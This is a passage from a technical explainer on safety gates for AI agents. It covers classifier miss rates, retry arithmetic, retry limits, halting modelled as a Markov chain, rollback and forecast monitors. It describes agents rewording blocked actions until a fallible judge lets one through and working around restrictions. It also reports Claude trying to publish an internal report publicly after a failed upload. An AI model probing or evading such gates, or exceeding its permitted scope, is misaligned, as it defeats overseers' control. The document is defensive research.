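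A developer can instead combine the judges' scores and apply a single threshold. When Ray averaged the scores of three judges on the AgentDojo items, the AUC was .839, compared with .814 for the best single judge. Ray did not test whether this small gain was statistically significant.

### Learned gates and their operating points

Comparing gates requires the miss rate and false-block rate of each gate at the threshold it uses, known as its operating point. These rates can vary between tasks. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of the violations in the set of 60 tool calls, with a false-block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, it missed 46%, with a false-block rate of 10%.

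Some newer gates try to detect danger that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, copy it into a shared folder and then create a public link, with each step looking routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that keeps a compact numerical summary of the run and predicts how the proposed action would change it. The gate uses this prediction to compute separate scores for immediate danger and accumulated risk. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with over five seconds for two of the gates that rely on a language model's reasoning.

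Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with six other gates on four benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 is a general content classifier. PolicyGuard, GuardAgent and AgentDoG-1.5 mainly judge the current action, while SafePred and TRACES also track or predict risk over the run. Each cell shows the percentage of unsafe runs in which the gate never intervened, followed by the percentage of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm.

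| Gate | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 59 / 78 | 33 / 6 | 84 / 0 | 57 / 1 |
| PolicyGuard | 78 / 67 | 63 / 25 | 46 / 2 | 15 / 33 |
| GuardAgent | 11 / 67 | 42 / 31 | 54 / 4 | 56 / 22 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 44 / 59 | 23 / 20 | 75 / 2 | 63 / 1 |
| SafePred | 63 / 44 | 67 / 5 | 63 / 1 | 85 / 31 |
| TRACES | 4 / 33 | 65 / 20 | 84 / 22 | 27 / 36 |
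| DreamGuard | 4 / 4 | 23 / 29 | 26 / 14 | 23 / 10 |

DreamGuard clearly performs best on SafetyDrift, but Lin and colleagues trained it and set its thresholds on other runs from the same benchmark. The SafetyDrift percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so the test probably included only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. One miss in 27 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 19%.

The other columns are less one-sided. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG-1.5 missed about as many unsafe runs as DreamGuard and raised fewer false alarms. On ASSE-Security, PolicyGuard missed fewer unsafe runs than DreamGuard but raised over three times as many false alarms. With only one operating point for each gate, we can't tell which would miss fewer unsafe runs at the same false-alarm rate.

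DreamGuard's thresholds also come from a conformal method, but Lin and colleagues calibrated them on safe runs. The method therefore limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about misses, the reverse of Ray's certificate. Both methods require exchangeability. When Lin and colleagues applied the same thresholds to AgentDojo, which has different tasks, the false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 29%.

In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73%, the highest of the gates tested, and a utility rate of 90%. An operator who wanted violations to be rare would still need an exact check for every rule that can have one.

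None of these miss rates can be used as m, because they count runs instead of actions. An unsafe run counts as caught if the gate intervenes at any point, even after the harmful step. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in every unsafe SafetyDrift run it caught, by an average of 3.6 steps. Stopping that early may prevent the harm, but if the specification permits the action that DreamGuard stopped, the benchmark counts a false block as a success.

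## What agents do after an action is blocked

An agent may respond to a refusal by trying again, so a gate that misses 5% of invalid attempts may have several chances to let one through. If the run continues, the next proposal comes from π(a | c′) instead of π(a | c), where c is the old context and c′ adds the blocked proposal and the refusal. This change can raise or lower the attempt probability p. A refusal that includes the $500 limit may make a $500 refund much more likely, while one that looks like a network fault may lead the model to send the same request again.

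In the case of the broken coffee machine, the refund agent could respond in four ways:

- **Repeat the call.** It requests the $700 refund again.
- **Correct the call.** It requests $500, which the rules allow.
- **Try another action towards the same end.** It asks a member of staff to approve the full amount, or it offers $200 in store credit on top of a $500 refund.
- **Give up.** It tells the customer that it can't help, and the customer doesn't even get the $500.

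Asking a member of staff is clearly permitted. Whether the store credit is permitted depends on the specification, and the gate will let it through if the developer never thought of it.

Repeating a call can also be the right response. If the gate refused a $300 refund because the customer had not confirmed it, the agent can ask for confirmation and, once the customer gives it, send the same request again. The request is now valid because the state has changed. Sankar and colleagues call this a recovery.

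### The arithmetic of retries

A deterministic gate always makes the same decision given the same request, state and history of executed actions. A refused call changes neither the state nor the history, so unless something else changes them, the gate will refuse the $700 refund no matter how many times the agent requests it. The retries waste time and money, but they don't make a violation more likely.

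The risk is different if the gate relies on a fallible judge and the agent varies its request. Suppose the judge misses each variant independently with probability m. The chance that it catches all of k variants is (1 − m)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

With m = 0.05 and ten variants, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| Variants tried | m = 0.05 | m = 0.01 | m = 0.001 |
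|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |

Variants of one request are rarely independent. In the earlier example, the judge caught every obvious attempt but missed half of the subtle ones, which made up 10% of the total. If rewording an attempt never changes whether it is obvious or subtle, ten tries will never get an obvious attempt through but will almost always get a subtle one through. The overall chance that at least one of ten variants gets through is then about 10%, compared with about 40% if the variants were independent.

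Refusals can also help an agent find variants of the blocked action that are more likely to get through. Suppose the agent learns something from each refusal, so the probability that the interlock misses the invalid action rises by five percentage points per attempt, from 5% on the first to 25% on the fifth. The chance that at least one of the five attempts gets through is then 56%, compared with 23% if the probability stays at 5%.

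If the judge is a language model that samples its answers, even an identical call can get through on a later try. The developer can prevent this by storing each refusal and applying it to identical calls until the relevant state changes.

### How often agents try again

On τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions (1.9 tries per action) with bare refusals, and 144 for 104 (1.4 per action) with hints. The table combines the results for all five models.

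| | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct blocked actions | 620 | 526 |
| Refusals followed by the same call and another refusal | 30% | 22% |
| Recovered actions | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The hints clearly helped, but agents did not recover from over 90% of blocked actions. Some of these actions had no valid version, so recovery was impossible.

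Identical repeats were much rarer in *AgentLTL*, a preprint by Elkoussy and Perez (2026). Seven models had to carry out multi-step procedures with simple arithmetic tools, while a gate checked rules about which tools to call, in which order and how often. In one setting, the gate blocked a violating call and returned a warning. The agents then immediately repeated the identical call in 4.1% of cases when the arguments were wrong, 1.1% when the order was wrong, 0.5% when the number of calls was wrong, and 0.2% when they had taken the wrong branch of the procedure.

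Agents could keep breaking a rule without raising these rates, because a changed call that broke the same rule did not count as a repeat. The software logged 135,223 violations in 2,520 runs, or about 54 per run, and one model, Gemma-4-26B, accounted for roughly 96,000 of them. The gate treated an immediate identical repeat as a deliberate override and let it run, so this setting would be unsuitable for a payment limit.

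The type of error seems to matter as well. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three trials per task. Under the strictest setting, the operating system allowed network access only to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only, and removed administrator privileges. The agents got no warning and encountered these restrictions only as ordinary error messages. About a third of the 2,051 trials with complete records contained at least one denial.

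| Type of denial | Trials affected | Denials | Denials per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privileges | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| File system | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

An estimated 62% of the network denials were retries of a destination that the system had already blocked in the same trial, with up to 86 tries at a single destination. Many of these retries may have come from package installers and similar programs, which retry failed downloads automatically, rather than from the model. Errors that look final, such as "read-only file system", were not followed by such retries. A network error looks more like a temporary fault, which may be why both programs and models try again.

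An agent's instructions can also encourage retries. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 messages or conversations from a public contest in which people tried to trick a payment agent into transferring money. The tests covered 14 models and five sets of rules. Under the strictest set, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but its prompt told it to call the transfer tool anyway and said that a guard would intercept the call. The gate denied 9,385 calls in 4,960 evaluations, an average of 1.9 per evaluation. Uchibeke, the preprint's only author, works for the company that makes the gate.

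Under three other sets of rules, which allowed payments to approved recipients, the gate denied 187 calls in 172 evaluations, or 1.1 per evaluation. The instruction to call the tool seems to have made agents more persistent, but the attacks and other settings also differed. In the replays of whole conversations, some of the repeated calls may have been responses to the attacker's next message rather than to the refusal.

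### Workarounds and giving up

Davidovich and colleagues also looked at what agents do when they stop repeating a blocked action. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each with the restrictions and 100 times each without. The median cost of a run roughly tripled with the restrictions. They attribute 97% of the increase to workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when the agent could not install it normally. The workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other it fell from 90% to 29%.

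The workarounds that succeeded in this test stayed within the restrictions because the operating system enforced those restrictions on every program the agent started. A developer would want a capable agent to find such workarounds. But when a gate covers only some tools, the same persistence could lead an agent to take an unchecked action. In the incident at Anthropic described earlier, a failed upload led Claude to try to publish an internal report on a public site.

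Few agents gave up early. The next table covers the 82 tasks that Davidovich and colleagues could show were still solvable under the restrictions.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

An early stop means a failed run among the shortest tenth of all runs on that task, so the count leaves out agents that gave up after a long run. Still, the restrictions mostly led to more timeouts and wrong answers. On the other seven tasks, no permitted solution existed, so stopping would have been the right response, but the agents ran into an average of ten denials per trial.

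All the researchers work for Accomplish AI, which ran the tests. They measured the drawbacks of restrictions, not their security benefits, so their results can't show whether the agents' persistence would have caused harm elsewhere.

### A limit on retries

The earlier formula for harm assumes that p is the same at every step. To allow for retries, let r be the chance that the agent responds to a refusal with another invalid proposal towards the same end. If the gate misses each proposal independently with probability m, the first attempt can lead to a violation in two ways. Either the gate misses it, or the gate catches it, the agent tries again, and the situation starts over. The chance H that a violation eventually gets through therefore satisfies

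H = m + (1 − m) × r × H,

which gives

H = m / (1 − (1 − m)r).

Now suppose the interlock allows at most K attempts before it hands the case to a person or ends the run. The chance of a violation falls to

H × (1 − ((1 − m)r)^K).

The table uses m = 0.05 and compares unlimited retries with a limit of three attempts.

| Chance r of another attempt | No limit | At most three attempts |
|---|---|---|
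| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 13% |
| 1 | 100% | 14% |

The limit makes little difference for an agent that usually stops or corrects itself, but it greatly reduces the risk from one that keeps retrying. This is useful because developers rarely know r in advance, and an attacker may be able to push it close to 1.

To set the limit, the developer can assume the worst case, r = 1, and choose the highest acceptable chance of a violation, δ. The limit K is then the largest whole number for which 1 − (1 − m)^K is at most δ. If δ is 10%, K is two when m is 0.05 and ten when m is 0.01. If δ is 1%, limiting retries cannot make a gate that misses 5% of attempts acceptable, because the first attempt already carries a 5% chance of a violation.

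The limit has to cover all attempts towards the same end. If it counts only identical calls, an agent that varies its request never reaches it. But counting every refusal in a run is too strict, because false blocks also count towards the limit. At the 0.4% rate of false blocks that Anthropic measured for auto mode, an agent that attempts 1,000 valid actions gets four false blocks on average, and about a 76% chance of at least three if the blocks are independent. A developer might therefore count refusals by tool and target, such as all refused refunds on order 4417, and set a higher limit for the whole run.

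A strict limit on violations can prevent an agent from finishing work that it would have completed after a few corrections. Elkoussy and Perez tested both the setting with warnings and one that ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | No gate | Block and warn | End after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
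| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

The limit reduced the average from 67% with warnings alone to 52%. Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost the most because they had gained the most from being able to correct themselves. Warnings alone raised the average by 1.9 points over no gate, but only because those two models improved. The other five gave fewer correct answers.

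Compliance with the rules followed a different pattern. Elkoussy and Perez scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Warnings improved this score for five of the seven models. Of the three settings, ending the run gave the lowest score for three models. One reason is that many rules required the agent to make certain calls, which it can't do after the run ends.

The tools in this test only did arithmetic, so violations did no harm. The results show that a limit can reduce the number of completed tasks, but they don't measure the harm it could prevent. Losing some completed tasks may be reasonable for an agent that moves money.

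### Bare refusals, explanations and repairs

A developer also has to decide what the gate should send back. Sankar and colleagues sorted their gate's 1,613 denials by what the agent would have needed to do to fix each call.

| Fix required | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of the agent's own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
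| Change the arguments | 252 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| None, because the action was already done | 191 |
| None, because the action was not allowed | 153 |

A bare refusal doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the agent has to guess whether to try a different amount, ask the customer or stop. In 344 cases, or 21%, every further try was pointless. A bare refusal does have the advantage of revealing little about how the gate works.

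Explanatory hints help the agent find the right fix. Agents that recovered from a blocked action usually completed the task, both with hints (35 of 47 episodes) and without them (25 of 33). When agents did not recover, they completed only about 35% of tasks in either setting. The hints therefore seem to help by making recovery more frequent, although recovery may also be easier on easier tasks.

Task success was two points higher with hints than with bare refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest Qwen model did worse with hints, but the hints probably didn't cause this. In 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare refusals, the run with hints had contained no refusals, and therefore no hints.

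Explaining why an action was blocked can guide the agent towards a gap in the rules. With the faulty per-call refund limit from the earlier example, a message about the limit may lead the agent to propose several smaller refunds, which the gate would allow. With a fallible judge, a detailed reason could help the agent find wording that the judge accepts, as in the example where m rose from 5% to 25%. None of these experiments measured how often this happens. A sensible compromise is to name the missing step when there is one, say when a refusal is final, and keep the judge's score and threshold out of the message.

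In automatic repair, a program corrects the blocked call instead of the model. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that tries up to 32 changes to a blocked call, in order of preference, and returns the first one it can prove the gate would allow. If an account has spent $60 of a $100 budget and the agent proposes to spend another $70, the program can reduce the amount to $40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

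The program found a permitted change for 88 of the 252 calls with wrong arguments, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases it sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. These changes cover only about 5% of all denials, because changing the arguments can't supply a missing approval or make a prohibited action permissible.

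Sankar and colleagues ran the program on recorded denials and never gave its repairs to an agent, so the effect of the repairs on task success is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded. Of the other 66 tasks, 7 succeeded. This difference is encouraging, but an agent that can find the correction may also be better at the rest of the task.

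A repaired call may be permitted without being what the customer wants. For example, a customer may have asked for a refund to a gift card because the old card account is closed. The program therefore needs a separate rule about which changes preserve the user's intent, and its proof is only as good as that rule. The repaired call also has to go through the gate again, because the state may have changed. The log should record the original attempt as well as the repaired call, or the developer will underestimate p.

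### Why a test needs a live gate

Suppose a developer tests two refund agents without a gate. Both propose a forbidden $700 refund in the same 2% of conversations, and each time the shop pays and the conversation ends, so their records are identical. The developer then adds a judge that blocks forbidden refunds but misses 5% of attempts. When refused, the first agent offers $500 instead, while the second tries up to nine more variants of the forbidden refund. If the misses are independent, a forbidden payment gets through in 5% of the conversations where the first agent proposes the $700 refund, and in 40% of those where the second does. Testing without a gate could not have revealed this difference, because neither agent was ever refused.

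By running the gate on recorded conversations, a developer can find out which actions it would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next. Recordings are still useful for studying the agent's first attempt at a blocked action. In the DTap tests, which used greedy decoding, Sankar and colleagues started the gated and ungated runs from the same state. In 83% of the pairs, the two runs were identical up to the first call that the gate stopped.

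Ray's paired runs, described earlier, show how large the difference can be. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it, a split that would have a probability of a few in a million if the gate made no difference. With the lenient gate, the split was 29 to 22, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. A developer who ran the lenient gate on the ungated recordings would have missed the 22 attacks that succeeded only in the gated runs, because that test could only show the gate removing successful attacks.

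Some of those 22 may be due to chance, and Uchibeke's data give an idea of how much randomness to expect. Under the three sets of rules that allowed payments to approved recipients, 68,970 pairs of evaluations differed only in whether the gate was present. In 1,220 of them (1.8%), the agent requested a payment in one evaluation but not in the other. Uchibeke points out that refusals can change what a model does next, but they can't explain these differences, because the gate acts only after the first request and can't affect whether there is one.

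In the same pairs, agents requested payments about equally often with and without the gate (25,420 and 25,362 evaluations), but money went to a forbidden recipient in 105 evaluations without the gate and in none with it.

Results vary more by chance on longer tasks. The largest Qwen model's results with bare refusals differed from its results with hints on 73 tasks, and on 51 of those neither run contained a refusal. A developer measuring a gate's effect should therefore run each task several times with the gate and several times without it. The runs without the gate show how much results vary by chance, and only a difference larger than that can be attributed to the gate.

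## How halting a run bounds the chance of harm

The strictest limit on retries ends the run at the first attempt the gate catches. A persistent agent then cannot try again, so the chance of harm stays below a fixed ceiling however long the run might have lasted. But many tasks stay unfinished. A simple model of a run gives both the ceiling and the share of tasks left unfinished.

### A run as a Markov chain

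A run can be modeled as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The run starts in the state "working" and can end in one of three absorbing states, which it cannot leave: "finished", "halted" or "harmed". At each step, the agent finishes its task with probability f, attempts an invalid action with probability p, or does neither and keeps working. The gate misses an attempt with probability m and otherwise halts the run. The transition matrix lists the probability of moving from the state in each row to the state in each column.

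| From | Working | Finished | Halted | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 − f − p | f | p(1 − m) | pm |
| Finished | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four steps turn this matrix into the chance of each ending.

1. Take the part of the matrix that covers moves between non-absorbing states and call it Q. Here it is the single number 1 − f − p.
2. Take the part that covers moves from non-absorbing to absorbing states and call it R. Here it is the row f, p(1 − m), pm.
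3. Add up I + Q + Q² + …, where I is the identity matrix. The sum equals (I − Q)^(−1) and gives the expected number of steps in each non-absorbing state. Here it is 1/(f + p).
4. Multiply the two to get the chance of each ending: B = (I − Q)^(−1)R.

With p = 0.02, m = 0.05 and a 2% chance of finishing at each step, a run lasts 1/0.04 = 25 steps on average. Multiplying the probabilities in R by 25 gives a 50% chance that the run finishes, a 47.5% chance that it is halted and a 2.5% chance that it ends in harm.

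If the gate blocks the action and lets the run continue, the probability p(1 − m) moves from the "halted" column to the "working" column. The chance of leaving "working" at each step is then f + pm = 0.021, so 95.2% of runs finish and 4.8% end in harm.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses nearly the same model. In that model, a run ends in approved completion, a safe stop or an "escape" beyond the agent's permitted scope. A monitor that ends runs adds a fourth absorbing state. Bouke also writes the chance of an escape as the chance of an attempt times the chance that the attempt takes effect.

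### The ceiling on harm

To see how harm grows with the length of a run, suppose the agent never finishes, so f = 0. Harm occurs at step t only if the first t − 1 steps contain no attempt and the gate then misses one. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(t − 1) × pm. Adding these probabilities over n steps gives

m[1 − (1 − p)^n].

The part in brackets is the chance of at least one attempt in n steps. It can't exceed 1, so the chance of harm can't exceed m. If the run continues after a block, the earlier formula 1 − (1 − pm)^n applies instead, and the chance of harm approaches 1 as n grows, for any positive p and m.

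| Steps | Harm if the run halts | Harm if the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | over 99.9% |

Over ten steps the two designs hardly differ, because few runs contain a second attempt.

The ceiling holds under fewer assumptions than the formula. Only the first attempt in a run can do harm, because the run ends whether the gate blocks that attempt or misses it. The chance of harm therefore can't exceed the gate's miss rate on first attempts, even if the probability of an attempt changes during the run or depends on the whole history. If an attacker makes the model attempt a violation at every step, a gate that misses 5% of first attempts still lets one through in only 5% of runs.

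Agents that make several calls at once can exceed the 5% ceiling. If three invalid calls arrive together and the gate checks and releases each one separately, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, assuming independent misses. Checking the calls in order and running nothing after the first refusal restores the ceiling.

The ceiling also applies to one run at a time. If each of 100 independent runs has a 2.5% chance of harm, the chance that at least one ends in harm is 92%.

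A continuing run is certain to cause harm only if it cannot end in some other way. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates a chain of risk levels from agent runs and concludes that every unsupervised agent eventually violates safety. It reaches this conclusion because a violation is the chain's only absorbing state. If the chain also has a state for finishing, as in the example above, the chance of an eventual violation can be as low as 4.8%. The chain's short-range forecasts are more useful. For example, it predicts a 46% chance of a violation within five steps from the "mild" risk level.

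### The cost in unfinished tasks

Halting cuts the share of harmed runs from 4.8% to 2.5%, but it also cuts the share of finished tasks from 95.2% to 50%. The ratio of harmed to finished runs is pm/f with either design, or one to 20, so in this model halting reduces harm only because the agent finishes fewer tasks.

If a violation costs the shop $1,000, halting saves money only if an unfinished task costs less than about $48. False blocks leave more tasks unfinished, because each one now ends a run. If the gate blocks 0.4% of the permitted actions that would have kept the run going, the share of finished tasks falls from 50% to 46%. If it blocks 5%, the share falls to 23%.

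The trade-off improves considerably when risk is concentrated in a few tasks. An example is the earlier set of 1,000 runs, in which 900 have a p of 0 and 100 have a p of 0.2, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Risk | After a caught attempt | Finished | Halted | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every task | continue | 95.2% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Same for every task | halt | 50.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
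| Concentrated in 10% of tasks | continue | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Concentrated in 10% of tasks | halt | 90.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |

In the concentrated case, halting prevents six-sevenths of the harm and lowers the task completion rate by less than 6 percentage points, because it mostly stops dangerous tasks. Real agents may be closer to this case, since the denials that Palumbo and colleagues recorded clustered in certain tasks.

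A limit on the number of steps is an alternative to halting. Bouke gives a formula for the longest run that keeps the chance of harm within a chosen tolerance. In the equal-risk example, a tolerance of 1% allows 12 steps with halting and 11 without, so halting makes almost no difference. At a tolerance of 3%, a run with a halting gate needs no step limit, while a run that continues after blocks has to stop after 46 steps.

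One practical advantage of halting is that developers can predict its effect from old logs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, replay recorded runs and find the first step at which a stricter gate would have acted. A gate that halts the run at that step prevents any later harm, but not harm that has already occurred. Logs are less useful for predicting the effect of a gate that lets the agent try again. In their tests in a simulated command-line environment, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such gates. Rerunning only the blocked episodes from saved states led to the same decisions as live tests.

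The replay works only if the log records when harm occurred. Without that information, Zhao and colleagues' upper bound on harm rose by a factor of up to 2.5. The replay also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the new gate, and telling the agent about it made the predictions wrong. A log of runs without halts doesn't show how bad it is to leave a task unfinished, so the developer has to supply that value.

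Published tests provide little evidence about this trade-off. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that 87 recorded violations, only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 20 did both.

### Automatic restarts

A developer may be tempted to recover the unfinished tasks by restarting each halted run automatically. Suppose the harness keeps restarting until a run succeeds or does harm, and let H be the overall chance of harm. The first run does harm with probability 0.025, and with probability 0.475 it halts and the situation starts over. Therefore

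H = 0.025 + 0.475H,

so H = 0.025/0.525, or 4.8%. This is exactly the figure for blocking without halting. The result holds for any values of p, m and f, because H always works out to pm/(pm + f). Automatic restarts bring back all the harm that halting prevented.

Limiting the number of runs gives intermediate results.

| Runs allowed per task | Finished | Left halted | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
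| 1 | 50.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 73.8% | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| No limit | 95.2% | 0% | 4.8% |

The same numbers apply to a single run that halts at its first, second or third caught attempt, because in a memoryless chain a continued run has the same probabilities as a new one.

Restarting a halted run can make harm more likely than letting it continue if the agent has to repeat its work. Suppose a task takes exactly 50 valid steps. If the gate blocks invalid actions and lets the run continue, harm occurs in 5.0% of cases. If it halts the run instead and allows unlimited restarts from the first step, harm occurs in 8.0%, because repeating steps gives the agent more chances to attempt a harmful action.

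The return to exactly 4.8% assumes that nothing changes between runs. If a person finds out why the agent made the attempt and fixes the cause before restarting it, p falls and the restart is safer. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) therefore lets software try to recover from a transient halt a fixed number of times, but requires an outside authority to clear a persistent halt. Restarts that a person approves without investigating are no safer than automatic ones.

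### When the risk changes during a run

The exact percentages are correct if p, m and f are constant, steps are independent and the agent has no memory. Retries and learning break these assumptions. The next table shows the results if the first caught attempt changes p for the rest of the run and all other numbers stay the same.

| p after the first caught attempt | Finished if the run continues | Harmed if the run continues |
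|---|---|---|
| 0 (the agent learns from the refusal) | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.02 (no change) | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 (the agent becomes persistent) | 81.7% | 18.3% |

Halting always results in a 2.5% chance of harm and 50% of tasks finished. It has no benefit for the agent that learns from one refusal, since continuing is equally safe and finishes almost twice as many tasks. For the persistent agent, halting prevents most of the harm. An automatic restart would also help that agent if a fresh context returned p to 0.02, because the overall chance of harm would be 4.8% instead of 18.3%. A restart doesn't help if p rose because of the task or stored memory that the new run reads.

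The miss probability can also change. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that harm becomes almost certain in a loop that never halts if each round has at least some fixed chance of harm. It also notes that this condition does not hold for a deterministic gate that blocks the same request every time.

There is some evidence that errors lead to more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 90.5% of GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain part of this gap. The paper also cites better evidence, an experiment in which inserting wrong answers into a model's own history lowered its later accuracy.

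Their model of this effect has three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If agents never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured, but the results suggest that detecting errors early could matter as much as preventing them.

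### When stopping is itself harmful

So far this section has assumed that the halted state is safe, but halting partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It has switched the website over but not yet copied the last records when the gate blocks an invalid action and halts the run. Customers whose records were not copied can no longer log in, even though every executed action was permitted.

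In the equal-risk example, a run that continues has a 4.8% chance of ending in harm. If more than 4.8% of halts lead to equally serious harm, halting is worse than continuing. In general, halting reduces harm only if leaving the run halted is less dangerous than letting it continue.

A safe stopping point is a state in which no rule is broken and none will be if the agent does nothing more. A developer can create more such points by changing the order of the work. The migration agent could copy and check every record before switching the website to the new database, so a halt during the copying leaves the old database in use. Where possible, the agent can also prepare changes in a separate area and release them all at once. To undo changes that have already taken effect, the developer needs a rollback.

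A rollback has to restore everything the agent changed, which can include much more than its files and context. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague for information. The agent changed its own chat account name to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's context would have erased its mistaken belief but would not have changed the account name back.

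Some effects, such as a sent email, cannot be reversed. The developer then needs a compensating action, such as a correction to the email or a refund for a mistaken charge, and this action can also fail. A restarted agent also needs a record of what has already taken effect. In a test that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

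Rollback doesn't help if the restored agent makes the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to its analysis, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the error was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated it. No person has checked this analysis. Almost none of the runs changed a shared system, so the study can't show how well rollback undoes effects outside the agents.

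Some kinds of harm remain after a run is halted, and someone has to repair them. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that accidentally lets an attacker add the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Halting the agent leaves the computer in the botnet. The paper therefore treats recovery as a separate task, in which the agent drops its original goal and plans a way back to a safe state.

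### Halting on a forecast

A monitor could intervene before an agent attempts anything invalid. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot is allowed to turn on the stove and to leave the kitchen, but doing both makes a violation likely. Halting the robot in the hallway would leave the stove on, so a useful intervention has to come before the robot leaves the kitchen or send it back.

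ProbGuard forecasts such violations with a Markov chain.

1. A developer chooses yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each possible combination is a state.
2. The software records runs and counts the moves between states. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", or 17%. The software adds one to the count for each possible move, so that a move it hasn't yet seen doesn't get a probability of zero.
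3. From these probabilities, it calculates the chance that a run in each state will never reach an unsafe one.
4. During a live run, it intervenes whenever that chance is below a threshold. It can halt the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model by 2026 standards. The last column of the table shows the number of unsafe runs divided by the number of completed runs.

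| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe per 100 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

If ProbGuard had halted runs at random, the last column would have stayed at 68, but it fell to 25, so the forecasts picked out the riskier runs. However, the strictest setting left about nine in ten tasks incomplete. With warnings, agents completed more than four times as many tasks, with only slightly more unsafe runs per completed task. Still, 14% of runs were unsafe, which would be far too many for an agent that handles money.

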